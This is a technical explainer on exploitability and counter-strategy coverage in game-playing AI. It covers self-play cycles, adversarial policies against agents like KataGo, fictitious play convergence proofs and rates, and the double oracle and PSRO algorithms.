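# Exploiter Agents, Population-Based Training and Policy-Space Response Oracles: How Much of an Opponent's Strategy Space They Cover

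## Self-play, counter-strategies and what coverage means

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against its current version. It needs no human teacher, it supplies an opponent of matching strength at every stage, and programs built on it have surpassed the best human players of chess and Go. But a program that beats nearly every opponent can still lose repeatedly to a strategy that never came up in training. The best-known example is in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), which describes an opponent trained to play against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human professional. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could beat that opponent.

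Several training methods expose a program to counter-strategies to its own play before outside opponents use them. The main ones are fictitious self-play, policy-space response oracles, population-based training and league training with exploiter agents. How much of an opponent's possible play they cover depends on what "cover" means, and defining it takes some game theory.

### Games, best responses and exploitability

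In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. A policy is a rule for what a player does in each situation. The rule can involve chance, such as raising three times in ten with a given poker hand. For a trained agent, "strategy" means the same thing as "policy". A player can also use a mixture of policies, drawing one at random before the game and keeping it until the end. The best response to an opponent, or to a mixture of opponents, is the policy that scores highest against it.

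A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium policy and takes each seat equally often will not lose on average to any opponent. *Student of Games* (2021), which describes a learning algorithm for such games, cautions that this guarantee means less when there are more than two players.

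Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this. Let $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be player 1's expected winnings when player 1 uses policy $\pi_1$ and player 2 uses $\pi_2$. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give the usual formula:

$$\operatorname{expl}(\pi)=\frac{\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}$$

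The first term is what the best possible attacker earns from seat 1 against $\pi_2$. The second is what $\pi_1$ earns when the best possible attacker sits in seat 2, so subtracting it adds the attacker's winnings from that seat. Any built-in advantage of one seat is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The result is the attacker's average winnings per game, which is zero exactly when the pair $(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ is a Nash equilibrium.

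Not all published figures use this scale. The sum without the halving is called NashConv, but *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that people often call it exploitability too. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on fighting video games, reports the attacker's win rate instead, so an unbeatable policy would score about 0.5 rather than 0.

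### How self-play goes round in circles

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to show what can go wrong. The entries are the row player's winnings:

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose the first version of an agent always plays rock, and each new version is a best response to the one before.

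1. Version 1 plays rock.
2. Version 2 plays paper, which beats rock.
3. Version 3 plays scissors, which beats paper but loses every game to version 1.
4. Version 4 plays rock, and the agent is back where it began.

Every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible value, even though a chart of progress would look excellent because each version beats its predecessor 100 per cent of the time. A player who chose rock half the time and each of the other options a quarter of the time would have an exploitability of only 0.25, since the best response, paper, wins half the games and loses a quarter. Choosing each option a third of the time reduces exploitability to zero. Averaging versions 1 to 3 produces this same strategy, so the trainer can get a perfect policy from bad ones by keeping the old versions and mixing them.

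Self-play goes wrong here because it assumes that a new version that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) spells out this assumption. It holds in a transitive game. In the simplest kind, each agent has a rating $f$, and the result between agents $v$ and $w$ is $f(v)-f(w)$. The assumption fails in a non-transitive game, where A beats B and B beats C but C beats A. The paper proves that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely one or the other.

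Even when agents can randomise, their policies generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically under naive self-play instead of settling at an equilibrium, as Rudolph and colleagues explain. They also argue that self-play does much better than its reputation when it is well tuned and has some added regularisation, a penalty that keeps the policy from becoming too one-sided. Cycles also occur in games that don't look like rock-paper-scissors. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) found them in simulated football penalties and sumo wrestling, where one would expect the better player to win, as professionals reliably beat amateurs.

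Match results are therefore a poor guide to exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to play Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm (learning by trial and error from rewards). The agent lost 0.72 units a game to a near-equilibrium player. A best response would have won about 2.4 from it, slightly more than a best response wins from a player who acts at random. The near-equilibrium player won less than a third of that because equilibrium play protects against loss and does not seek out an opponent's mistakes. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for a digital card game, where agents that were closely matched head to head scored 28 points apart against a learner trained to beat them. This evidence is weaker because there was only one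 such training run per agent.

### Why a failed attack proves little

The maximum in the formula is taken over all possible policies. In a small game, a computer can find the true best response by searching the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly $10^{14}$ decision points, and infeasible for no-limit hold'em (about $10^{160}$) or Go (about $10^{170}$).

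The substitute is to train an attacker. One freezes the agent under test, the victim, so that it becomes a fixed part of the environment. What was a two-player game is then a one-player problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning can work on it. The product is an adversarial policy. But it is only one candidate among all those the maximum ranges over, so for any attacker $a$ playing from seat 1,

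$$J(a,\pi_2)\le\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2),$$

and likewise from the other seat. Whatever the attacker wins is a lower bound on what the best response would win.

A successful attack therefore proves that a strategy is exploitable, even if the attacker is crude. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) used local best response, an approximation that takes little computation. It looks a few moves ahead and uses a rule of thumb for the rest. They still showed that leading poker programs, including the second and third best in that year's computer poker competition, were substantially more exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

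A failed attack leaves the question open. How far a lower bound can fall short is visible where the true answer is known, and Timbers and colleagues tested their own trained attacker and local best response against three deliberately silly poker players in a simplified no-limit game. The figures are in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) and add up both seats:

| Victim | True best response | Trained attacker | Local best response |
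| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each attacker took almost all of the available winnings from a victim against which the other missed about a third. Local best response does so well against the caller because its rule of thumb assumes an opponent who always calls. These victims are about as weak as possible, and I expect the gaps to be less predictable against strong ones.

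In chess, the same trained attacker learned to beat an agent saved after 50,000 training steps but made no progress against versions saved after 100,000 or more. Even at full strength, the agent could not beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, above level 5, so the attacker's failure does not show that the later versions were safe. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. Something similar probably happened in Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) alternately trained attackers and defenders. Three attackers did poorly against their intended victims, but a later attacker beat every version, including those three victims.

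Using many different attackers raises the lower bound but does not give an upper bound. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), which deals with attackers that tamper with what an agent observes, found that attack settings that work against one defence often fail against others, and so ran 2,328 attackers against each agent. Bighashdel and colleagues use the term "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium" for a set of policies that such a search failed to refute with the resources available.

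Exploitability may also be too blunt a measure for chess and Go, even if one could compute it. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess agent with one losing line and an agent that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, although they differ in how hard the winning strategy is to find. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure the computation needed to train a successful attacker. Here too the evidence is one-sided, because a known attack sets an upper limit on that computation but does not rule out an attack that needs less.

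### Three sets of counter-strategies

If what matters is how hard a counter-strategy is to find, it also matters who is looking. Three sets are easy to confuse.

The largest set of counter-strategies contains all of them, whether or not anyone ever discovers them. Exploitability is defined over this set. The next set contains the counter-strategies that a trained attacker finds, which depend on the learning algorithm, the computing budget, the starting point and the attacker's access to the victim. Wang and colleagues, for instance, let their attacker query KataGo's neural network while planning its moves. The last set contains the human-reachable strategies, which human players can find and carry out.

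Trained attackers and humans each find some counter-strategies that the other does not. In Gleave and colleagues' simulated contests, some of the attackers won by collapsing into contorted positions that disrupted the victim's play. A person could not practically do this, because it requires controlling a simulated body joint by joint. But a human can bring an idea about the game that an attacker starting from random play may never find. Li and colleagues treat trained attackers and human players as two separate tests because trained attackers are limited by what the learning algorithm can do. In Street Fighter, both succeeded against agents from fictitious self-play, policy-space response oracles and league training, and the humans did so with tactics as simple as a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks.

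The human set also grows. Go players had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness their attacker found. Then one of them, an expert player, studied the attacker's game records and went on to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any help from a computer. So "human-reachable" has to include what people can do after being shown, and a test against players who have not been shown will understate it. (Tseng and colleagues' term "human-robust" means something else, namely that an agent makes no game-losing blunder that a human would have avoided.)

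Coverage is the extent to which training has taught an agent to answer the counter-strategies in one of these sets, so a claim about coverage is incomplete unless it specifies the set. An agent can cover a strategy it has never met. For example, no strategy can beat a player who picks rock, paper and scissors equally often, on average. A population may also look complete when it lacks some strategies. If it contains only rock and paper players, paper looks unbeatable. Balduzzi and colleagues, who use "coverage" for how much of a game's range of interactions a population spans, warn that an agent which appears dominated may belong to a cycle nobody has fully observed.

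### Four methods and the evidence about them

Fictitious self-play trains each new policy against the average of all its predecessors, which removes the cycle in the example above, though often slowly. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep a set of policies, solve the game restricted to that set, train a best response to the solution, add it to the set and repeat. Population-based training runs many agents at once, copying the better ones and varying their settings. Bighashdel and colleagues, like many others, use the name more loosely for any training against a population, and count PSRO as a variant. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, introduced league training for the agent AlphaStar. League training draws opponents from a growing collection of current and frozen agents, including exploiters trained only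 to find weaknesses in the others.

The evidence on these methods differs in which counter-strategies it covers. Convergence theorems cover all possible counter-strategies, but they assume a reliable supply of best responses and as many rounds as needed. Exact measurements of exploitability also cover all counter-strategies and apply to agents that have actually been trained, but they are limited to smaller games. Rudolph and colleagues can compute exploitability in under two minutes for five games with millions of distinct situations each, which are large for such work but tiny compared with Go or StarCraft. The measurements that big projects make within their own leagues cover only the strategies in the league and any that the researchers held back for testing. Attackers trained against a finished agent give lower bounds on its exploitability.

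Games against people are the most direct evidence about the strategies people can find, but what they show depends on the conditions of play. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked StarCraft II players while playing under anonymous accounts, so its opponents did not know they were facing it and could not prepare. Vinyals and colleagues say that these games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

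## Fictitious self-play: the convergence theorems and their speed

Fictitious play is the oldest of these methods, and the theorem behind it covers every possible counter-strategy. George Brown described it in a RAND Corporation report in 1949 and published it in 1951 as a procedure for solving zero-sum games. Two players play the same game repeatedly, and in each round each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past play.

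Let $A$ be the payoff table, so that the row player wins $A_{ij}$ when the row player chooses action $i$ and the column player chooses action $j$. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the frequencies with which the two players used their actions in the first $t$ rounds. The next moves are

$$i_{t+1}\in\arg\max_i\,(Ay_t)_i,\qquad j_{t+1}\in\arg\min_j\,(A^\top x_t)_j,$$

and the averages become

$$x_{t+1}=\frac{t\,x_t+e_{i_{t+1}}}{t+1},\qquad y_{t+1}=\frac{t\,y_t+e_{j_{t+1}}}{t+1},$$

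where $e_i$ stands for always playing action $i$. The newest move therefore has a weight of $1/(t+1)$ in the average. This is the modern form, in which both players move at once. In Brown's version the players took turns, as Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, so one of them could already respond to the other's newest move.

The usual measure of progress is the duality gap, $\max_i(Ay_t)_i-\min_j(A^\top x_t)_j$. It equals NashConv, which is twice the exploitability defined above. In the following run of rock-paper-scissors, both players start with rock and break ties between best responses in the order rock, paper, scissors. They always make the same move, so one set of counts describes both.

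| Round | Move | Rocks so far | Papers so far | Scissors so far | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rock | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Paper | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Paper | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Scissors | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.57 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.44 |
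| 10 | Rock | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.40 |

The players keep cycling, but more and more slowly: one rock, three papers, five scissors, then seven rocks, nine papers and so on. The move in any single round remains just as exploitable. Only the average improves, and not steadily. After round 3, paper and scissors are equally good replies, the tie-break picks paper, and the gap rises again. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Yuanhao Wang, 2025) gives exact counts for this run. After 900 rounds, the players have chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 and scissors 320, and the gap is 0.044, a tenth of what it was after round 9.

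### Why the averages converge

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the gap goes to zero in every finite two-player zero-sum game, regardless of how the players break ties or whether they move together or in turn.

Her proof tracks the total each row would have earned against all the column player's moves so far, and the total each column would have lost against all the row player's moves. The difference $D(t)$ is the largest row total minus the smallest column total. The gap is $D(t)/t$, so it is enough to show that $D$ grows more slowly than $t$.

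The proof is by induction on the size of the game. If each player has only one action, $D$ is always zero. Suppose the theorem holds for every smaller game that results from deleting rows or columns, and fix a small target $\varepsilon$. Then, for some $T$, $D$ grows by less than $\tfrac12\varepsilon T$ over $T$ rounds in any of the smaller games. The proof divides the history of the full game into blocks of $T$ rounds and considers what can happen in each block.

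- Some action is never a best response during the block. The players then move exactly as they would in the smaller game without that action, so $D$ grows by less than $\tfrac12\varepsilon T$.
- Every action is a best response at some point in the block. No total can change by more than the largest payoff, $a$, in a round, so all the totals are still close together at the end. Robinson shows that $D$ is then at most $4aT$, however large it was before.

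$D$ is at most $4aT$ at the end of the last block of the second kind, and after that it grows by less than $\tfrac12\varepsilon$ a round on average. It is therefore below $4aT+\tfrac12\varepsilon t$, and so below $\varepsilon t$ once $t$ reaches $8aT/\varepsilon$.

The same argument also gives a convergence rate, but a slow one. Each extra row or column multiplies the waiting time by a factor proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, and reducing an $m$-by-$n$ game to a single entry takes $m+n-2$ deletions. The gap after $t$ rounds is therefore $O(t^{-1/(m+n-2)})$. For a 10-by-10 game the exponent is $-1/18$, so the bound shrinks tenfold only when the number of rounds grows by a factor of $10^{18}$.

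Robinson's theorem does not extend to all games. In the 1960s Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum game with two players, each with three actions, in which the averages never converge.

### How slow it can be

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap falls as $t^{-1/2}$ in every zero-sum game. This was plausible because close relatives of fictitious play converge at that rate, and a continuous-time version converges faster, at a rate of $1/t$. But for more than fifty years nobody could prove it or improve on the bound from Robinson's argument.

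*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) showed that the conjecture fails if an adversary can break ties. In their game, each player names a number from 1 to $n$, and the row player wins a point if the numbers match. Ties are very common in this game, and with the worst tie-breaking the gap falls only as $t^{-1/n}$. The construction is recursive. One player repeats a single number while the other brings the remaining numbers level, and then both play a slow run of the game with one number fewer.

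Nobody would break ties like this in practice. In Daskalakis and Pan's simulations with random tie-breaking, the gap seemed to fall as $t^{-1/2}$. In 2021, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved that rate for the same game when each player breaks ties in a fixed order. This left open a weaker form of the conjecture that assumes some sensible tie-breaking rule.

Wang refuted that form in July 2025 with a 10-by-10 game in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap falls as $t^{-1/3}$. Nine of the ten actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the players use the tenth only in the opening round. Play stays in one copy for a long phase, moves to the next copy, and eventually comes back. Because of the payoffs between copies, time spent in the other two undoes the progress made in the first. The length of phase $k$ is proportional to $k^2$, so $k$ phases take of order $k^3$ rounds.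 By then the best action has a running total of order $k^2$, and dividing that by the number of rounds gives a gap of order $1/k$, or $t^{-1/3}$.

In autumn 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that there is no slowest rate of this kind. For every whole number $k\ge2$, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which the gap falls as $t^{-1/k}$. They start with rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly enlarge the game. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ adds $2k+3$ actions. These restore the relative scores in the old game so that the players can go through another long stretch of it. After a prescribed first move, every best response is unique, so a better tie-breaking rule would not speed up convergence. They worked out the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and the proof checker Lean has verified the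 proof.

The practical difference between these rates is large:

| How the gap falls | Actions per player in the constructed game | Rounds needed to cut the gap tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $t^{-1/2}$ | 4 | 100 times as many |
| $t^{-1/3}$ | 11 | 1,000 times as many |
| $t^{-1/4}$ | 20 | 10,000 times as many |
| $t^{-1/8}$ | 76 | 100 million times as many |

These slow games are artificial. For games with random payoffs, Daskalakis and Pan's simulations again suggested a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, and which features of a game ensure that rate is an open question. But the slow games are built from nested cycles, and cycles are the reason for using fictitious play. No theorem shows that a large non-transitive game like StarCraft converges at the faster rate. Even at $t^{-1/2}$, fictitious play needs a lot of compute if every round requires training a new best response.

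Changing the algorithm can speed up convergence. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) replace the fixed weight $1/(t+1)$ for the newest move with whatever weight makes the gap smallest. In rock-paper-scissors, this rule gets stuck after round 3 of the table above, because the tie-break proposes paper and adding more paper widens the gap. Their "almost greedy" version therefore sets a small minimum weight, and its gap falls as $1/t$, with a constant that depends on the game. It was also faster than ordinary fictitious play in their experiments on random games. However, each step requires the exact gap, which is easy to calculate from a payoff table but which nobody can calculate for Go.

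Another option is to soften the best response so that every action keeps some probability. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games* (Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright, 2024) proves that about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are then enough to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$, which is Karlin's rate. This assumes that the players know the payoffs and each other's current policies. If they see only their own winnings, which is close to the usual situation in reinforcement learning, the proven upper bound rises to slightly more than $(1/\varepsilon)^8$. Cutting the gap tenfold could then take 100 million times as many rounds, though the actual number may be much lower.

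### Converging without settling

A shrinking gap does not mean that the average policy settles down. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives conditions under which it never can:

- Neither player has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that some other policy beats whatever the opponent does.
- One player's equilibrium policies fill a region of positive volume in the space of that player's mixtures.
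- All of these equilibrium policies use every action with positive probability.
- The player's average starts outside that region, as it does when there is no history yet.

Under these conditions the player's average cannot converge to any single policy, whatever the tie-breaking rule. A small example has two actions for the row player and three for the column player:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&\tfrac14\\0&1&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}$$

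The third column loses the column player a quarter of a point whatever the row player does, and it is the best choice whenever the row player uses the first action between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. Every policy in that range is an equilibrium policy for the row player. But while the row player's average is strictly inside the range, the column player keeps choosing the third column, which gives the row player no reason to switch. The row player repeats the same action until the average leaves the range, and in Moon's simulation the average swings between 25 and 75 per cent indefinitely.

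This does not harm coverage, because every policy in the region is equally safe and the average still approaches the region. But knowing when to stop is harder, because the policy may never stop changing. Games whose payoffs come from a continuous random distribution have a single equilibrium, so the result does not apply to them, but games with whole-number payoffs can meet the conditions.

### Sequential games and learned best responses

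A payoff table needs a row for every complete plan of play, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations in the game. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) showed in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* how to run fictitious play directly on the situations.

The difficult part is averaging. Suppose a poker player mixes two policies equally. One always reaches the last betting round and always bluffs there, while the other gets that far only one time in ten and never bluffs. Averaging the two bluffing rates gives 50 per cent, but an opponent who has reached the last round is probably facing the first policy and will see a bluff 10 times in 11. The correct average weights each policy by how often its own choices lead to the situation $s$:

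$$\sigma(s,a)=\frac{w_1\,\pi_1(s,a)+w_2\,\pi_2(s,a)}{w_1+w_2},\qquad w_k=\lambda_k\,r_k(s)$$

Here $\pi_k(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $k$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$, $\lambda_k$ is that policy's share of the mixture, and $r_k(s)$ is the probability that a player using policy $k$ makes the choices that lead to $s$. With this weighting, fictitious play on situations is equivalent to fictitious play on complete plans and has the same convergence guarantee. In Leduc poker (the miniature game from the examples above), the weighted version reliably came much closer to equilibrium than an older method without the weighting.

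This version still has to visit every state of the game in every round. To avoid that, Heinrich and colleagues replaced both exact steps with machine learning. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response from games against the opponents' average policies, and supervised learning estimates the player's own average policy by imitating recorded examples. They call this fictitious self-play.

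Fictitious self-play relies on a 2006 proof by David Leslie and Edmund Collins that fictitious play still converges with imperfect best responses and slightly wrong averages, provided that these errors shrink to zero. The weight of the newest policy must also shrink to zero, though not so fast that learning stops early. The condition on best responses is easier to meet than it sounds, because the average changes less and less from round to round. If a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to the old average, and the new average gives weight $\alpha$ to the latest policies, then the same policy is within $\varepsilon+\alpha(R-\varepsilon)$ of the best response to the new one, where $R$ is the range of possible payoffs. The learner only has to make up the small added loss. The 2015 paper left open whether a fixed amount of computation per round is enough to guarantee this.

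With five minutes of computing time, the exact version did better than fictitious self-play in six-card Leduc poker but learned more slowly when the deck had 60 cards. In a game equivalent to the last betting round of limit Texas hold'em, with realistic assumptions about the players' hands, fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.11 after 30 seconds, while the exact version was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds.

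Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, then used neural networks for both steps. Each agent in neural fictitious self-play has two networks, and each network has its own memory:

| | Best-response network | Average-policy network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it learns | The value of each action against the opponents' recent mix of play | How often the agent's past best responses chose each action |
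| How it learns | Reinforcement learning (Q-learning) | Supervised learning |
| What its memory holds | All recent moves, with their rewards and the situations that followed | The agent's own moves, but only from games in which it played its best response |
| What happens when the memory is full | New entries replace the oldest | New entries replace random ones, so that the whole history stays evenly represented |

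At the start of each game, an agent chooses at random whether to follow its best-response network or its average-policy network. In the main experiments it followed the best-response network 10 per cent of the time. Agents use both because always playing their averages would generate no examples of new best responses to add to those averages, while always playing best responses would mean they were no longer training against averages.

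In Leduc poker, exploitability fell to 0.06, a level the exact method typically reaches after about 1,000 rounds. The process diverged when the average-policy network learned only from a window of recent moves. Ordinary Q-learning in self-play did not approach equilibrium either, even when Heinrich and Silver trained a separate network to record its average behaviour.

Learning also slows convergence. In matching pennies, a game with two actions per player, exact fictitious play converged in 200 iterations, while the neural version needed more than 3,000, according to *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019).

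In limit Texas hold'em, the agent lost to the three best programs of the 2014 computer poker competition by between 14 and 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths, so this is a respectable result for an agent that started with no knowledge of poker strategy. But it is only weak evidence about coverage, because match results don't measure exploitability.

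### What deep learning does to the guarantee

The convergence theorem holds for the average policy as the number of rounds goes to infinity, when best responses are exact or become exact. Deep learning does not fully meet any of these conditions, and each unmet condition affects coverage differently.

The average policy is represented only by a network trained to imitate it. Heinrich and colleagues' theorem on learning the average from examples assumes that the opponents in those examples give every action some probability, so that every situation eventually comes up. In a large game with a finite memory of examples, many situations come up rarely or never. An opponent can steer play towards these situations, where the network has to generalise from others, and the theorem doesn't guarantee how well it will do so.

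The policy that plays may not even be the average. In the hold'em matches, Heinrich and Silver used a version that always takes the average network's most probable action. During training it did better than the true average against one of the competition programs, losing about 20 thousandths of a big blind per hand instead of 50. But it no longer randomises, and good play in poker generally requires randomising. The change that improved the match results probably made the agent easier to exploit. (AlphaStar's variant, prioritised fictitious self-play, departs from the theorem in another way, by giving harder past opponents more weight.)

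Finite time matters less in small games than in large ones. The hold'em agent's memory also favoured recent experience, so the weight of new policies did not shrink to zero as the theorem requires. When Heinrich and Silver gave new policies a constant weight in the exact method, its exploitability seemed to level off instead of continuing to fall. Such an agent is partly protected against every counter-strategy, but its remaining exploitability is unknown unless someone can measure it.

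The most serious failure is in the best responses. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), neural fictitious self-play converges if the best-response network's value estimates converge to the optimal ones. Nobody can guarantee that for deep networks. Heinrich and Silver tested how much errors matter by adding random noise to exact best responses. More noise led to worse results, but the policies kept improving at every noise level they tried. This is only mildly reassuring, because a learning algorithm can miss the same strategy every time, whereas random noise makes a best response somewhat worse without excluding any strategy.

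Their Leduc agents, for example, at first chose a random action 6 per cent of the time, and this rate fell towards zero during training. In a game with three actions per move, such an agent would play a particular sequence of five moves, none of which it already favours, about once in 300 million games. If the sequence earns a reward only when complete, the agent will probably never learn it.

Suppose a learner playing rock-paper-scissors never discovers scissors. Fictitious play chooses rock once and paper in every later round. After 100 rounds, the gap over the two moves the learner knows is 0.02, compared with 0.14 in a normal run of the full game, so training appears to be going unusually well. The true gap is 1.96 out of a possible 2, because scissors wins 99 games out of 100. Fictitious self-play with learned best responses can therefore cover only the counter-strategies that the agent's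 own learning algorithm can find.

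## Policy-space response oracles: the algorithm and its worst cases

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight, including the early bad ones, so newer policies need many rounds to outweigh them. The double oracle algorithm also keeps its past policies but calculates the best way to mix them. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced it for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent tries to watch it with hidden sensors.

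As a payoff table, this game has a row for every path the robot could take and a column for every way of placing the sensors. There are too many rows to write out, but if the robot knows how likely each placement is, it can calculate the expected cost of passing through each spot. An ordinary shortest-path program can then find the route with the lowest total, which is the robot's best response. Computer scientists call a procedure that returns best responses an oracle, and this algorithm uses one for each player.

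### The double oracle loop

1. Give each player a small set of policies, such as one arbitrary policy each.
2. Write out the payoff table for these policies only. This is the restricted game. Solve it for an equilibrium, which is a mixture over each player's set.
3. For each player, find the best response to the opponent's mixture among all the policies of the full game.
4. If neither best response earns more than the restricted equilibrium does, stop. Otherwise, add the best responses to the sets and go back to step 2.

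When the loop stops, each mixture is a best response to the other in the full game, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The best responses are useful before then too. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the current mixtures and $v$ is what player 1 wins on average when both players play an equilibrium of the full game, then

$$\min_{\pi_2}J(\sigma_1,\pi_2)\;\le\;v\;\le\;\max_{\pi_1}J(\pi_1,\sigma_2).$$

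The difference between the two bounds is the duality gap from the previous section, and the algorithm can stop once this gap is small enough.

In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the loop adds paper in round 1 and scissors in round 2. In round 3 the restricted game is the full game, so its solution is exact. Fictitious play still had a gap of 0.044 after 900 rounds. The contrast is even greater in the games Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono built to slow fictitious play. In the one with 76 actions per player, double oracle can add at most 75 actions to each player's set before it finishes.

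The intermediate results are no better than those of naive self-play, though. The mixture is pure rock in round 1 and pure paper in round 2, and both are maximally exploitable.

On the robot problem, double oracle needed between 14 and 47 rounds, even on a map of 269 by 226 cells. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, it took 18 seconds, while solving the problem as a single linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran short of memory. Double oracle was quick because few policies mattered. In the example McMahan and colleagues illustrate, the opponent's optimal mixture puts 99 per cent of its weight on four placements.

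### What PSRO changed

Other researchers developed similar ideas in different ways. Bighashdel and colleagues trace one of these ideas to work on artificial evolution, where populations tended to lose useful traits and later need them again. In 2003, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack proposed a "Nash memory", an archive that keeps the strategies in an equilibrium of all those found so far. In 2009, Julian Schvartzman and Michael Wellman used a simple form of reinforcement learning to find best responses.

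Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combined these ideas with deep learning and named the result policy-space response oracles. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning replaces the exact best response. Before each training game, the program draws one opponent policy from the current mixture and keeps it fixed for that game. The learner therefore faces a one-player problem, as a trained attacker does against a frozen victim.

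The payoff table also becomes an estimate, because nobody can calculate exactly how two neural networks will fare against each other. The program has them play many games and records the average result. When each player has $K$ policies, the next round adds $2K+1$ entries to the table. In a game that ends in a win (+1) or a loss (−1), estimating one entry to within about 0.01 takes some 10,000 games. A 100-by-100 table would need 100 million games, besides those used for training.

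The third change is that any rule can choose the mixture for the next best response. This rule is the meta-solver, and several older methods turn out to be PSRO with a particular meta-solver:

| Where the meta-solver puts the weight | Resulting method |
| --- | --- |
| All on the policy the opponent is currently training | Independent reinforcement learning, or self-play if both players share one policy |
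| All on the newest finished policy | Iterated best response, which goes round in circles in rock-paper-scissors |
| Equally on all finished policies | Fictitious play |
| On an equilibrium of the restricted game | Double oracle |
| Close to an equilibrium, but with a minimum weight for every policy | Projected replicator dynamics |

The last of these, which was new, simulates a population in which successful policies gain share, but no policy's share can fall below $\gamma/(K+1)$, where $K+1$ is the number of policies in the set. Lanctot and colleagues added this minimum because training a best response against an exact equilibrium gives it no experience of situations that the equilibrium never reaches. In Leduc poker, a $\gamma$ of 0.4 gave the least exploitable results, which means that at least 40 per cent of the weight was spread evenly over all policies, good and bad.

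The meta-solver affects which policies the loop discovers. Suppose the set contains rock and paper. The equilibrium of that restricted game is to play paper every time, so the next best response is scissors. Against an equal mixture of rock and paper, the best response is paper, which is already in the set. This is why fictitious play chose paper three times in a row in the run shown earlier and reached scissors only in round 5.

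Large projects also often solve the restricted game only approximately. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki note in *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) that the usual solvers are iterative and run on a limited computing budget.

### Agents that fit their training partners

Lanctot and colleagues developed PSRO partly because of exploitability and partly because they had found that agents trained together did badly with agents they hadn't trained with, even ones produced by the same training procedure.

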